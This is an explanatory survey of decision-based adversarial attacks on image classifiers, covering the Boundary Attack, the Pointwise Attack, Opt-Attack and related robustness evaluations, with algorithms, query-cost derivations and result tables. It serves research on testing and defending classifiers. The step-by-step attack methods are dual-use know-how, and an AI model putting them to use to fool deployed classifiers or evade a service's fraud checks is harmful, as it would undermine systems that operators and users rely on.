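# Decision-based adversarial attacks after the Boundary Attack: the Pointwise Attack and the reduction of model queries

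## What a decision-based attacker sees, and how the Boundary Attack works

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label for it, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". A decision-based adversarial attack changes an image until the classifier returns a wrong label, and the attacker sees only these labels. The attacker wants to find a small change with few queries, where each query is one image sent to the classifier. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack that worked on large neural networks. It found changes about as small as those found by attackers who know the whole model, but it needed more than a million queries per image. Researchers have since tried to reduce that number, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still calls this the primary challenge for attackers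 who can only query a model.

A classifier internally computes a score for each class and returns the single class with the highest score, called the hard label. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of the large experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly scale its images to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Such an image is a list of 150,528 numbers, or coordinates, and therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the surface between the region with the original label and all the points that count as a success for the attacker.

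A perturbation is the difference between the changed image and the original, and it is adversarial if it moves the image across that boundary. Brendel and colleagues give the example of VGG-19, a standard image network. It correctly recognises a tiger cat but returns "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values, even though people still see the cat.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one label that the attacker chose in advance. The targeted attack is harder because the region of one class is only part of the region of all wrong classes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) expresses both goals with a single function φ, which equals 1 if the changed image has a label the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. The attacker looks for the image with φ = 1 that is closest to the original. Each evaluation of φ takes one query, in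 which the attacker sends one image and receives one label.

This definition doesn't require an adversarial image to look like anything, and the Boundary Attack depends on that. If the original shows a cat and the model labels random noise "jellyfish", the noise counts as adversarial because its label differs from the original's.

### What a query returns

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which is how much a small increase in each coordinate would raise or lower a score. One backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 of these values. A score-based attacker doesn't know the weights but receives the scores. If a slight change lowers the score for "tiger cat" from 0.93 to 0.92, the attacker knows the change helped, and can estimate the gradient by trying many such changes. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted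 label, which is "tiger cat" both before and after the same change, and so can't tell whether the change helped.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) describes the difficulty in terms of optimisation. The usual attacks minimise a loss that is computed from the model's scores and varies continuously with the image. With only labels, the loss is a step function, constant inside each region and jumping at the boundary. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so inside a region it doesn't show the attacker which way to change the image.

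An attacker can get around this by training a surrogate model, attacking it with gradients, and hoping that the result also fools the real model. Brendel and colleagues distinguish these transfer attacks from decision-based ones because transfer attacks need information about the training data and defenders can train a model to resist them.

The rules for the attacker have hardly changed since. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), on untargeted attacks, and *GuidedRay* (2026), on targeted ones, both let the attacker see the model's top label but not its architecture, parameters or scores. *GuidedRay* also limits the size of the perturbation and the number of queries per image (the query budget), and it gives the attacker at least one image of the target class to start from.

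In an untargeted attack, the attacker only needs to know whether the label has changed. This yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less if the attacker could have predicted it. A query whose answer is 95% certain beforehand yields about 0.29 bits on average. The signs of the gradient alone, plus or minus for each coordinate, amount to 150,528 bits, so without further assumptions an attacker would need at least 150,528 answers to learn them all. Working attacks need only a rough direction, which takes far less information, but the gap explains why queries are the scarce resource. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that a score-based query returns the whole output layer. For ImageNet, that means up to 1,000 real numbers instead of one bit.

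Queries also take time and cost money. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. They also noted that an operator could treat a long run of similar images as fraud.

### Three sizes for one perturbation

An attacker might add the perturbation (0.5, 0, −0.1, 0) to an image with four coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The perturbation's L0 norm is the number of changed entries, which is 2. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(0.5² + 0.1²) = √0.26 ≈ 0.51. Its L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.5.

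The perturbation (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has an L2 norm of 0.4 and an L∞ norm of 0.2, so it is smaller than the previous one by both measures. Its L0 norm is twice as large, because it changes all four entries rather than two. The smallest adversarial perturbation therefore depends on the choice of norm. The Boundary Attack minimises the L2 norm.

L0 and L2 distances can be confusing to compare across papers. A colour pixel has three coordinates, so an L0 distance depends on whether it counts pixels or coordinates. L2 grows with the size of the image, so Brendel and colleagues report the squared L2 norm divided by the number of coordinates (0.26 / 4 = 0.065 in the example). Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) call this the mean squared distance. Their software package *Foolbox*, which includes the reference code for the Boundary Attack, computes it after rescaling all values to run from 0 to 1.

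### Finding the boundary along a line

Suppose the attacker has the original image and some adversarial image, however different from it. The label changes somewhere along the straight line between them, so the line must cross the decision boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint. If it is adversarial, there is a crossing in the half nearer the original; otherwise, there is one in the other half. The attacker keeps the half known to contain a crossing and repeats the process.

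This is binary search. Each query halves the segment, so ten queries make it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times shorter, and twenty make it about a million times shorter. Without other knowledge of where the crossing lies, both outcomes of a query are about equally likely, so each answer provides close to one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can. Chen and colleagues stop the search once the segment is shorter than a set threshold and return its adversarial end, so the output always counts as a success.

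Binary search finds how far to go along one line, but the attacker must still choose the line. Brendel and colleagues note that searching along a random direction yields perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient-based attacks. The boundary may pass very close to the original in some direction that a random line misses.

### The Boundary Attack step by step

The Boundary Attack keeps one adversarial image at all times and tries to bring it closer to the original while it stays adversarial.

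1. **Start.** For an untargeted attack, draw every coordinate at random between 0 and 255, and redraw the image until its label differs from the original's. For a targeted attack, take any image that the model assigns to the target class.
2. **Step sideways.** Draw a random direction from a Gaussian distribution and scale the step to a length of δ times the current distance from the original. Then project the result onto the sphere around the original on which the current image lies. The candidate has moved, but it is as far from the original as before.
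3. **Step inwards.** Move the candidate straight towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance.
4. **Accept or reject.** Query the candidate. If it is still adversarial, it becomes the current image. If the label has reverted, drop it and draw a new direction from the old position.

Inward steps alone would act as a slow binary search, bringing the image up to the boundary and leaving it stuck there. The sideways step moves it to a nearby place where the boundary may be closer to the original, making room for another inward step. The walk ends near a point where no neighbouring part of the boundary is closer, so the line back to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This point need not be the closest one overall. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, it settled into two different minima.

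The attacker has to choose δ and ε, and the attack adjusts both as it runs. Up close, a smooth boundary looks flat, and from a point on a flat boundary half of all random sideways steps stay on the adversarial side. The attacker therefore queries the sideways candidate by itself before adding the inward step, and tracks how often it is still adversarial. If the share is far below 50%, the step is too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attack reduces δ; if it is 50% or above, the attack increases δ. With this extra check, a successful move takes two queries.

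The attacker shortens the inward step, ε, when it fails too often and lengthens it when it succeeds too often. The inward steps must shrink as the image approaches the original, and the attack has converged when ε reaches zero. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* documentation, both step sizes in the reference code start at 0.01 and change by a factor of 1.5. By default the code runs up to 5,000 iterations with at most 25 random directions in each, for a maximum of 125,000 directions.

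### How small the perturbations are

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box methods. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes the sign of the gradient once and looks for the shortest step in that direction that fools the classifier. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats. The Carlini and Wagner attack runs a longer numerical optimisation. They tested the attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet, using three networks for ImageNet. The scores are median squared L2 distances per coordinate, so lower is better for the attacker.

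| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

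The Boundary Attack ranks first on CIFAR-10 and second everywhere else, although it uses only the model's predicted labels. On ResNet-50, its score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ lies between DeepFool's 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and Carlini and Wagner's 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. That corresponds to an L2 norm of about 0.12 for the whole image, or a typical change of less than a tenth of one grey level out of 255. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round most of this change away, so the score is better read as a measure of how near the decision boundary is than as the size of a change that would survive in a saved image.

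The Boundary Attack's win over the Carlini and Wagner attack deserves some caution. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran with its default settings, and on ResNet-50 it did three times worse than the much faster DeepFool. A tuned version would probably have done better, so the near-tie with DeepFool is more informative.

In the targeted comparison, the Boundary Attack came second to Carlini and Wagner on all three models tested, narrowly on CIFAR-10 (3.3 × 10⁻⁵ against 3.0 × 10⁻⁵) and by more on VGG-19 (9.9 × 10⁻⁶ against 5.7 × 10⁻⁶). The Boundary Attack's VGG-19 figure is about 34 times its untargeted one. Because these figures are squared distances, requiring a particular label made the median perturbation nearly six times as long.

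Labels are harder for a defender to hide than gradients. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its gradients vanish, and FGSM failed outright against distilled networks. Distillation raised the Boundary Attack's score from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score more than doubled, but the perturbations remained tiny because distillation had flattened the gradients without moving the boundary much.

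### What they cost

Brendel and colleagues compared how much computation the attacks needed by counting passes through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1,200,000 forward passes and no backward passes. Every forward pass is a query for a decision-based attacker, so attacking one image at 1,800 queries a minute would take about 11 hours.

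That is the count to full convergence. According to the paper, perturbations become nearly invisible much sooner. In one untargeted run shown there, the mean squared distance fell from 0.14 at the start to 0.008 after 1,053 queries and to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ after 4,513, which is a typical change of under three grey levels. It did not reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ until query 200,667.

That run seems to have been fast. Chen and colleagues later ran the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet images, also against a ResNet-50, and measured a median L2 distance of 36.86 after 1,000 queries, 31.95 after 5,000 and 2.71 after 20,000. Spread over all coordinates, these distances correspond to typical changes of about 24, 21 and 2 grey levels, so the median image was still visibly noisy after 5,000 queries. With a target label, the median distance was still 40.92 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues were proposing a competing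 attack, but they used the public code with its suggested settings. Their results don't contradict the figure of 1.2 million, but they suggest that "much sooner" means tens of thousands of queries rather than a few thousand.

On ResNet-50, the distance to the original image shrinks by a factor of roughly 1,200 between the starting noise and the converged result. If every accepted step brought the image 1% closer, about 700 accepted steps would be enough. The attack needs over a million queries because ε soon falls far below 1%. This happens largely because random sideways steps make so little progress in a space this large. In d dimensions, the component of a random step along any one direction that brings the boundary closer is typically about 1/√d of the step's length, or 1/388 for an ImageNet image.

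### What the attacker throws away

A rejected candidate uses a query and leaves the current image unchanged, but it still gives information about where the boundary lies. Suppose the boundary near the current image is flat, and let its normal be the perpendicular direction that points into the adversarial region. If a sideways step makes the label revert, the step had a component against the normal, and the opposite step would have stayed adversarial. If the label doesn't revert, the step had a component along the normal. Either result rules out half the directions in which the normal could point.

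In two dimensions, a handful of such answers would narrow the normal down to a thin wedge. In 150,528 dimensions they narrow it down far more slowly, but combining them would still help, and the Boundary Attack does not combine them. It draws each new proposal at random, as likely to head the wrong way as the last, and a rejection affects only the running success rate that sets the step sizes. Holding the sideways steps near 50% acceptance makes each of those queries yield almost one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. This tuning increases the waste, because the attack uses hardly any of that information.

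Chen and colleagues identify these rejections as one source of the attack's inefficiency, and their method combines the accepted and rejected proposals to estimate the normal. Brendel and colleagues had already suggested at the end of their paper that later versions could condition each proposal on the recent history of successes and failures.

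## 2018: the Pointwise Attack removes changed pixels one at a time

The Boundary Attack moves every coordinate of an image at once and reduces the L2 norm of the perturbation, so it doesn't measure how few pixels an attacker would have to change. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise Attack, a decision-based attack, to measure this. It starts from a noisy image that the model misclassifies and restores pixels to their original values, one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong.

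Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack to test a defence rather than to save queries, and they judged it by the size of its perturbations. The number of queries it needs is easy to derive, though, and researchers still used it as a baseline in 2022 and 2026.

### A classifier without usable gradients

The defence, which Schott and colleagues called analysis by synthesis (ABS), was a new kind of classifier for MNIST, a dataset of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in total. An ordinary network turns an image directly into ten scores, whereas ABS uses ten generative models, each trained to produce images of one digit from eight numbers. To classify an image, ABS searches for the eight numbers with which each model best reproduces it, then returns the digit whose model gives the best match. Each search tries 8,000 random starting points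 and then runs 50 steps of gradient descent from the best one. A few stray pixels make the image slightly harder to reproduce, so the scores should change only gradually as an attacker changes the image.

This design makes gradient-based attacks hard to run, because the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole search. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. Most earlier defences, such as defensive distillation, had only hidden their gradients. A second version, binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

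Decision-based attacks avoid this problem. The Boundary Attack covered the L2 norm, and the Pointwise Attack added the L0 norm. Schott and colleagues also wanted to test a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3. At the time, experts considered it the only effective defence. Its training used the L∞ norm, so they could use an L0 attack to test whether it also resisted large changes to a few pixels.

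### The algorithm

1. **Start.** Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Keep adding more until the label changes.
2. **Restore.** Go through the changed pixels. Put one back to its original value and query the image. If it is still adversarial, leave that pixel restored. If the label has reverted, change the pixel back to its noisy value.
3. **Repeat.** Go through the pixels that are still changed. Stop when a full pass restores none of them.

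The attack is greedy: it accepts every improvement as soon as it finds one, and it never changes a restored pixel again.

The attack makes repeated passes because whether it can restore a pixel depends on which other pixels are still changed. Some of the noise may happen to support the original label, and once the attack has removed it, a pixel that it couldn't restore before may no longer be necessary. One pass would be enough if restoring a pixel could only ever push the image towards its original label, because a pixel that the attack needs while 20 others are changed would then still be needed when only ten of them are.

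### Why the order matters

Suppose the noise has changed four pixels. The image is adversarial if pixel 1 is still changed, or if pixels 2 and 3 both are. Pixel 4 has no effect. The table shows the attack's steps for two different pixel orders.

| Query | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore 1: still adversarial | Restore 4: still adversarial |
| 2 | Restore 2: label reverts | Restore 3: still adversarial |
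| 3 | Restore 3: label reverts | Restore 2: still adversarial |
| 4 | Restore 4: still adversarial | Restore 1: label reverts |
| 5 | Second pass, restore 2: label reverts | Second pass, restore 1: label reverts, stop |
| 6 | Restore 3: label reverts, stop | |

The first order ends with two changed pixels after six queries, and the second ends with one changed pixel after five queries. With pixels 2 and 3 changed, the attack is stuck in a local minimum because restoring either one brings back the original label. To reach the better solution, it would have to change pixel 1 again, but the algorithm has no step that does this.

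Schott and colleagues therefore ran the attack ten times on each image and kept the best result. In the example, the attack removes pixel 1 only if it tries that pixel before both 2 and 3, which happens in a third of all random orders. The chance that all ten runs remove it is 1 in 59,049. But if a single run finds the best solution only 5% of the time, ten runs still miss it about 60% of the time.

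### How many queries it takes

Let m be the number of coordinates that the starting noise changed. The first pass takes m queries, one for each. If the pass restores anything, the next pass covers at most m − 1 coordinates. In the worst case, every pass restores exactly one, until a single changed coordinate is left and restoring it gives back the original image. The total is then

m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2.

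For the four pixels in the example, this limit is ten queries, not counting those the attacker uses to find the starting noise.

The Pointwise Attack needs a modest number of queries on MNIST. Schott and colleagues also ran salt-and-pepper noise as a separate attack. Against a plain convolutional network (CNN), the median successful noise changed 44 pixels. Starting from 44 changed pixels, one pass of the Pointwise Attack takes 44 queries, and the worst case is 990. Against ABS, the noise had to change about 183 pixels, so one pass takes 183 queries and the worst case is 16,836. Ten runs take ten times as many queries.

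If the start changes every coordinate of a 224 × 224 colour image, a single pass takes 150,528 queries, about an eighth of the 1.2 million that the Boundary Attack needed to converge on ResNet-50. At 1,800 queries a minute, that pass would take 84 minutes, and the worst case of 11.3 billion queries would take about 12 years. The number of queries depends on how many coordinates the noise changed, not on the image size itself, so a start that changed 1% of the coordinates would need only about 1,500 queries for its first pass.

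Restoring one coordinate at a time is also a poor use of queries when most of the noise is unnecessary. Suppose only 1,000 of the 150,528 changes matter. In more than 99% of the first-pass queries, the image will still be adversarial, so each query yields about 0.06 bits of information on average. If the 1,000 are scattered at random, restoring 100 coordinates at once would keep the image adversarial about half the time, and each query would yield close to one bit.

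### The extra binary search in the code

The paper describes an attack that either restores a pixel completely or leaves it alone. According to its documentation, the published code in Foolbox also runs a binary search between the adversarial value and the original value of each coordinate. Suppose a pixel was 0 in the original and the noise set it to 1. If the image stays adversarial as long as the pixel is at least 0.6, the search brings it down to just over 0.6.

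This step reduces the L2 norm. The pixel still differs from the original, so the L0 norm still counts it, but its contribution to the L2 norm falls from 1 to about 0.6. The L∞ norm falls only if the largest changes shrink. Foolbox calls this option "l2_binary_search" and enables it by default. Its older documentation lists mean squared distance as the attack's default measure.

MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019), a separate version from Huawei's machine-learning framework, first restores coordinates as in the paper, except that after every success it shuffles the coordinates and starts a new round instead of finishing the pass. This wastes queries because the attack may repeatedly test a pixel that must stay changed. Suppose the noise changed 44 pixels and the attack can never restore nine of them. Complete passes take 53 queries: 44 to restore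 the other 35 pixels and nine more to confirm the result. Restarting after each success takes about 73 on average.

The code then tries once more to restore each remaining coordinate, and if that fails, it halves the interval ten times. Reducing the L2 norm this way takes 11 queries per coordinate, or 99 for nine pixels, which can be more queries than it took to find the nine pixels. MindSpore's default limit of 1,000 rounds also makes the code unsuitable for dense noise on large images. Each round restores at most one coordinate, so the restoring phase would stop after restoring less than 1% of a fully changed ImageNet image.

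### What the attack found on MNIST

Schott and colleagues compared ABS and binary ABS with four other models: the plain CNN, a CNN that rounds its inputs, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which returns the label of the most similar training image) and Madry's network. The table gives median perturbation sizes, so higher numbers mean a more robust model. The L2 figures are ordinary distances, whereas Brendel and colleagues reported squared distances per coordinate for the Boundary Attack.

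| Model | Noise alone, L0 | Pointwise, best of ten, L0 | Accuracy with up to 12 pixels changed | Boundary Attack, L2 | Pointwise, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 44 | 9 | 19% | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| CNN with rounding | 44 | 11 | 39% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 | 34% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Madry | 13.5 | 4 | 0% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 78% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 36.5 | 82% | 6.0 | 3.1 |

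The accuracy column refers to the same ten-run Pointwise Attack. The attack fooled the plain CNN by changing a median of nine pixels, about 1% of the image. The median was 22 pixels for ABS and 36.5 for binary ABS.

Madry's network did worst, with a median of four changed pixels. Its training had covered small changes to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise can turn a pixel from black to white. Schott and colleagues concluded that the defence had overfitted to the L∞ norm. This weakness may be specific to MNIST. Croce and Hein (2019) ran the Pointwise Attack on other networks in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. An L∞-trained MNIST model again did worse than a plain one (1.6% accuracy against 25.6% with up to 15 changed pixels), but on CIFAR-10 the L∞-trained model did better (28.6% against 15.2% with up to ten changed pixels).

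### Why rounding favours the Pointwise Attack in L2

On the plain CNN, the Boundary Attack finds much smaller L2 perturbations than the Pointwise Attack, with a median of 1.2 against 3.4. The Pointwise Attack does better on binary ABS, with a median of 3.1 against 6.0. It has the better L2 score on only two of the six models, the two that round their inputs. Rounding is the likely cause, because ABS and binary ABS share the same trained weights and differ only in the rounding and in a correction of at most 6% to each class score.

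With rounding, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.49 without any effect, but at 0.5 the model treats it as white. The label can change only where some pixel crosses 0.5, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at right angles.

The Boundary Attack tunes its steps for a boundary that looks flat from close up, which doesn't work at a corner. Suppose an image keeps its wrong label only while 20 pixels stay above 0.5, and all 20 are just above it. A random step moves each pixel up or down, so all 20 stay above the threshold only about once in a million tries. The attack then shortens its steps, but this doesn't help when the pixels are right at the threshold, because a corner has the same shape at every scale. The steps shrink towards zero and the attack stops, even if much shorter perturbations exist. The Pointwise Attack changes one pixel at a time, so restoring one pixel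 can't push another across its threshold.

The size of the perturbations fits this explanation. For the rounding models, Schott and colleagues cleaned up the result of every attack by setting each pixel either to its original value or to 0.5, whichever left the model's decision unchanged, so no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.5. An L2 norm of 6.0 therefore requires at least (6.0/0.5)² = 144 changed pixels, while 3.1 requires at least 39. The Pointwise Attack would evidently have restored many pixels that the Boundary Attack left on the wrong side of the threshold.

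Neither attack came close to the shortest perturbations found for binary ABS. DeepFool found those, with a median size of 1.4, using gradients that Schott and colleagues estimated from the model's scores. It probably kept the perturbations small by changing grey pixels at the edges of the digit, whose values start near 0.5 and need to change only slightly. The Pointwise Attack starts from random noise and does not specifically target such pixels.

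### Why a better attack can lower the numbers

An attack finds an image that the model gets wrong, which gives only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation. The smallest one could be much smaller than the one found. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier looks almost as robust as ABS when judged by noise alone, with a median of 161 pixels against 182.5. The Pointwise Attack reduced the nearest-neighbour classifier's median to ten pixels.

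Croce and Hein did the same to the Pointwise Attack a year later with their attack, CornerSearch. It first tries changing each pixel on its own to each of its extreme values. A grey pixel has two, black and white, and a colour pixel has eight, because each of its three channels can be 0 or 1. The attack ranks these changes by how far they move the model's scores towards a wrong class. It then combines two changes at a time, then three, and so on, drawing at random from the 100 best and favouring the higher-ranked ones. It stops at the first combination that changes the label.

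This process doesn't depend on the order in which an attacker removes noise, so it can't get stuck in the same way. But it needs the model's scores and many queries. With Croce and Hein's settings, an MNIST attack that ends at seven pixels may use 1,568 queries on single pixels and up to 60,000 on combinations.

Croce and Hein ran both attacks on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, repeating the Pointwise Attack ten times per image. They counted a colour pixel once, however many of its channels had changed.

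| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 92.35% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 7 | 99.56% | 2 |
| SparseFool (white-box) | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |

The Pointwise Attack comes within one pixel of CornerSearch on both datasets, although it uses only labels. It also changes fewer pixels than SparseFool, a white-box attack that minimises the sum of the changes rather than their number. Two other white-box attacks in the comparison do no better than SparseFool on MNIST, and the better of the two changes a median of 11 pixels on CIFAR-10.

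These medians come from ordinary networks, and the gap is larger on networks trained to resist perturbations. Croce and Hein trained one CIFAR-10 model against sparse changes that are hard to see. With up to ten pixels changed, its accuracy was 41.6% under the Pointwise Attack and 5.6% under CornerSearch, so a defender who used only the Pointwise Attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness. CornerSearch also gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. On an MNIST model trained against L2 perturbations, accuracy with up to 15 pixels changed was 73.0% under the Pointwise Attack, 55.4% under CornerSearch and 34.0% under Croce and Hein's white-box gradient attack.

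### A test with a guarantee on the other side

A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial image exists within some distance. Schott and colleagues estimated this bound for ABS in the L2 norm, with a mean of 0.69 over the MNIST test set. Their best attacks found adversarial images at a median distance of 2.3, far above the estimated bound.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, gave a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change (the L0 norm) to fool a different classifier, and used the Pointwise Attack to find an upper bound. Their defence keeps 45 randomly chosen pixels of an MNIST image, deletes the other 739, and uses a network to classify the digit from what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

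An attacker who changes a few pixels affects only the samples that happen to include one of them. With d pixels in the image, k kept in each sample and ρ changed by the attacker, the probability that a sample includes at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For d = 784, k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is about 0.38. If 88% of the samples vote for the correct digit, an attacker who changes eight pixels can remove at most 38 percentage points, so the correct digit keeps a majority. Because the defence estimates the vote from a finite number of samples, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty. The median guarantee over the MNIST test set was eight pixels.

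Levine and Feizi chose the Pointwise Attack partly because the defence's vote has no usable gradient, and partly because Foolbox's reference code allowed a direct comparison with the earlier results. The defence classified 10,000 samples per query, which was so slow that they tested only 275 images. They ran the attack ten times per image and also counted abstentions by the classifier as successes. The median perturbation was 31 pixels.

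For a typical image, the smallest adversarial change is therefore between about eight and 31 pixels. This gap may exist partly because the attack can get stuck, and partly because the guarantee assumes that every sample with a changed pixel could become a vote for the wrong digit. In practice, the network still recognises many of those samples.

Levine and Feizi concluded that their model, with a median of 31 pixels, was more robust to L0 attacks than any that Schott and colleagues had tested. They cite Schott and colleagues for medians of 16.5 pixels for ABS and 22 for binary ABS, but the 2018 table by Schott and colleagues gives 22 and 36.5. Levine and Feizi may have worked from a different version of the paper. Their model would rank second if the 2018 figures were used. Both rankings compare upper bounds from a single attack, and a stronger attack might lower one model's figure more than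 the other's.

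## 2018 to 2020: searching for the best direction

The Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack both keep an adversarial image and change it step by step. Opt-Attack, introduced in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, instead searches for the direction in which a straight line from the original image reaches the decision boundary in the shortest distance. This distance usually changes gradually with direction, so the attacker can estimate its gradient and use gradient descent to reduce it.

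Measuring the distance takes about ten queries for each direction the attacker tries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduced this to one. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) stopped estimating slopes and, for the L∞ norm, tried only directions made up of +1s and −1s.

### The distance along a ray

Let x₀ be the original image, y₀ its label, and f(x) the label that the model returns for an image x. A direction θ is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate. Dividing θ by its Euclidean length ‖θ‖ gives a step of length 1. For an untargeted attack, the ray distance is

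g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀.

For a targeted attack with target label t, the condition becomes f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) = t. Some rays never reach an adversarial image, and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines g(θ) as infinite for these. Once the attacker has found a good direction θ*, the adversarial image is x₀ + g(θ*)θ*/‖θ*‖. Researchers still build attacks on this function, including the one in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

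Each query returns only a label, which changes abruptly at the boundary, but the distance to the boundary can vary smoothly with direction. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is 1 unit away. A ray at an angle α to the shortest route reaches the boundary after 1/cos α units, which is 1.02 at 10°, 1.15 at 30° and 2 at 60°.

The same formula shows how far a random ray has to travel to reach the boundary. Like the Boundary Attack's random steps, the ray typically has a component of only about 1/388 along the shortest route, so even if it heads towards a flat boundary, it travels hundreds of times farther than necessary. Opt-Attack starts by measuring 100 random directions and keeping the best, but sampling more of them would not help much. In a test on ResNet-50, 480,000 random directions produced no adversarial image within an L2 distance of 3.11. Opt-Attack reached that distance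 on average with about half as many queries.

### How Opt-Attack measures distances and slopes

To measure the distance to the boundary along the first direction, the attacker queries evenly spaced points on the ray until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the last two points. The evenly spaced queries help because a ray can cross the boundary several times, and a binary search over the whole ray might find a later crossing.

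Later measurements take fewer queries because each new direction differs only slightly from the last. The attacker first queries the point at the previous distance v in the new direction. If the model returns the original label, the attacker increases the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes; otherwise, the attacker reduces it by 1% at a time until the original label returns. When the boundary is within 1% of v, two queries are enough to bracket it. Eight more queries, each halving the bracket, narrow it to about 0.004% of the distance, for a total of ten.

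To estimate the slope, the attacker draws a random direction u from a Gaussian distribution, turns θ slightly towards it, and measures the distance again:

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u.

This is a finite-difference estimate. If the distance grew, the next step moves θ away from u, and if it shrank, towards u. A larger change in distance leads to a larger move. Opt-Attack uses β = 0.005, and dividing by β multiplies any error in the measured difference by 200, so g has to be measured accurately.

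A single random direction reveals little about a space with 150,528 dimensions, so Opt-Attack averages the estimates from 20 of them. At ten queries each, that takes 200 queries. The attack then updates the direction,

θ ← θ − ηĝ,

and tries several values of the step size η, which requires further measurements of g.

Using fewer trial directions would have saved many queries on MNIST. With five per step, the attack reached an average L2 distance of 1.055 after 59,901 queries. With 20, it reached 1.011 after 126,486 queries, an improvement of only 4% for about twice as many queries. One direction per step was too few, because the attack ended at a distance of 2.05, although it used only 9,820 queries.

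### Opt-Attack compared with the Boundary Attack

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* compared the two attacks on 100 images from each dataset. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network from 2015, untargeted Opt-Attack reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after 127,086 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,407. With roughly twice as many queries, the distances fell to 3.11 and 3.77. Both attacks had a success rate of 100%, but the experiment counted an adversarial image at any distance as a success.

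The reduction in queries was larger on MNIST. Opt-Attack reached a distance of 1.049 after 51,683 queries, whereas the Boundary Attack had only reached 1.109 after 143,357. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack was slightly ahead after about 141,000 queries, with a distance of 0.221 against Opt-Attack's 0.237. The new formulation improved the search, but each measurement still required many queries.

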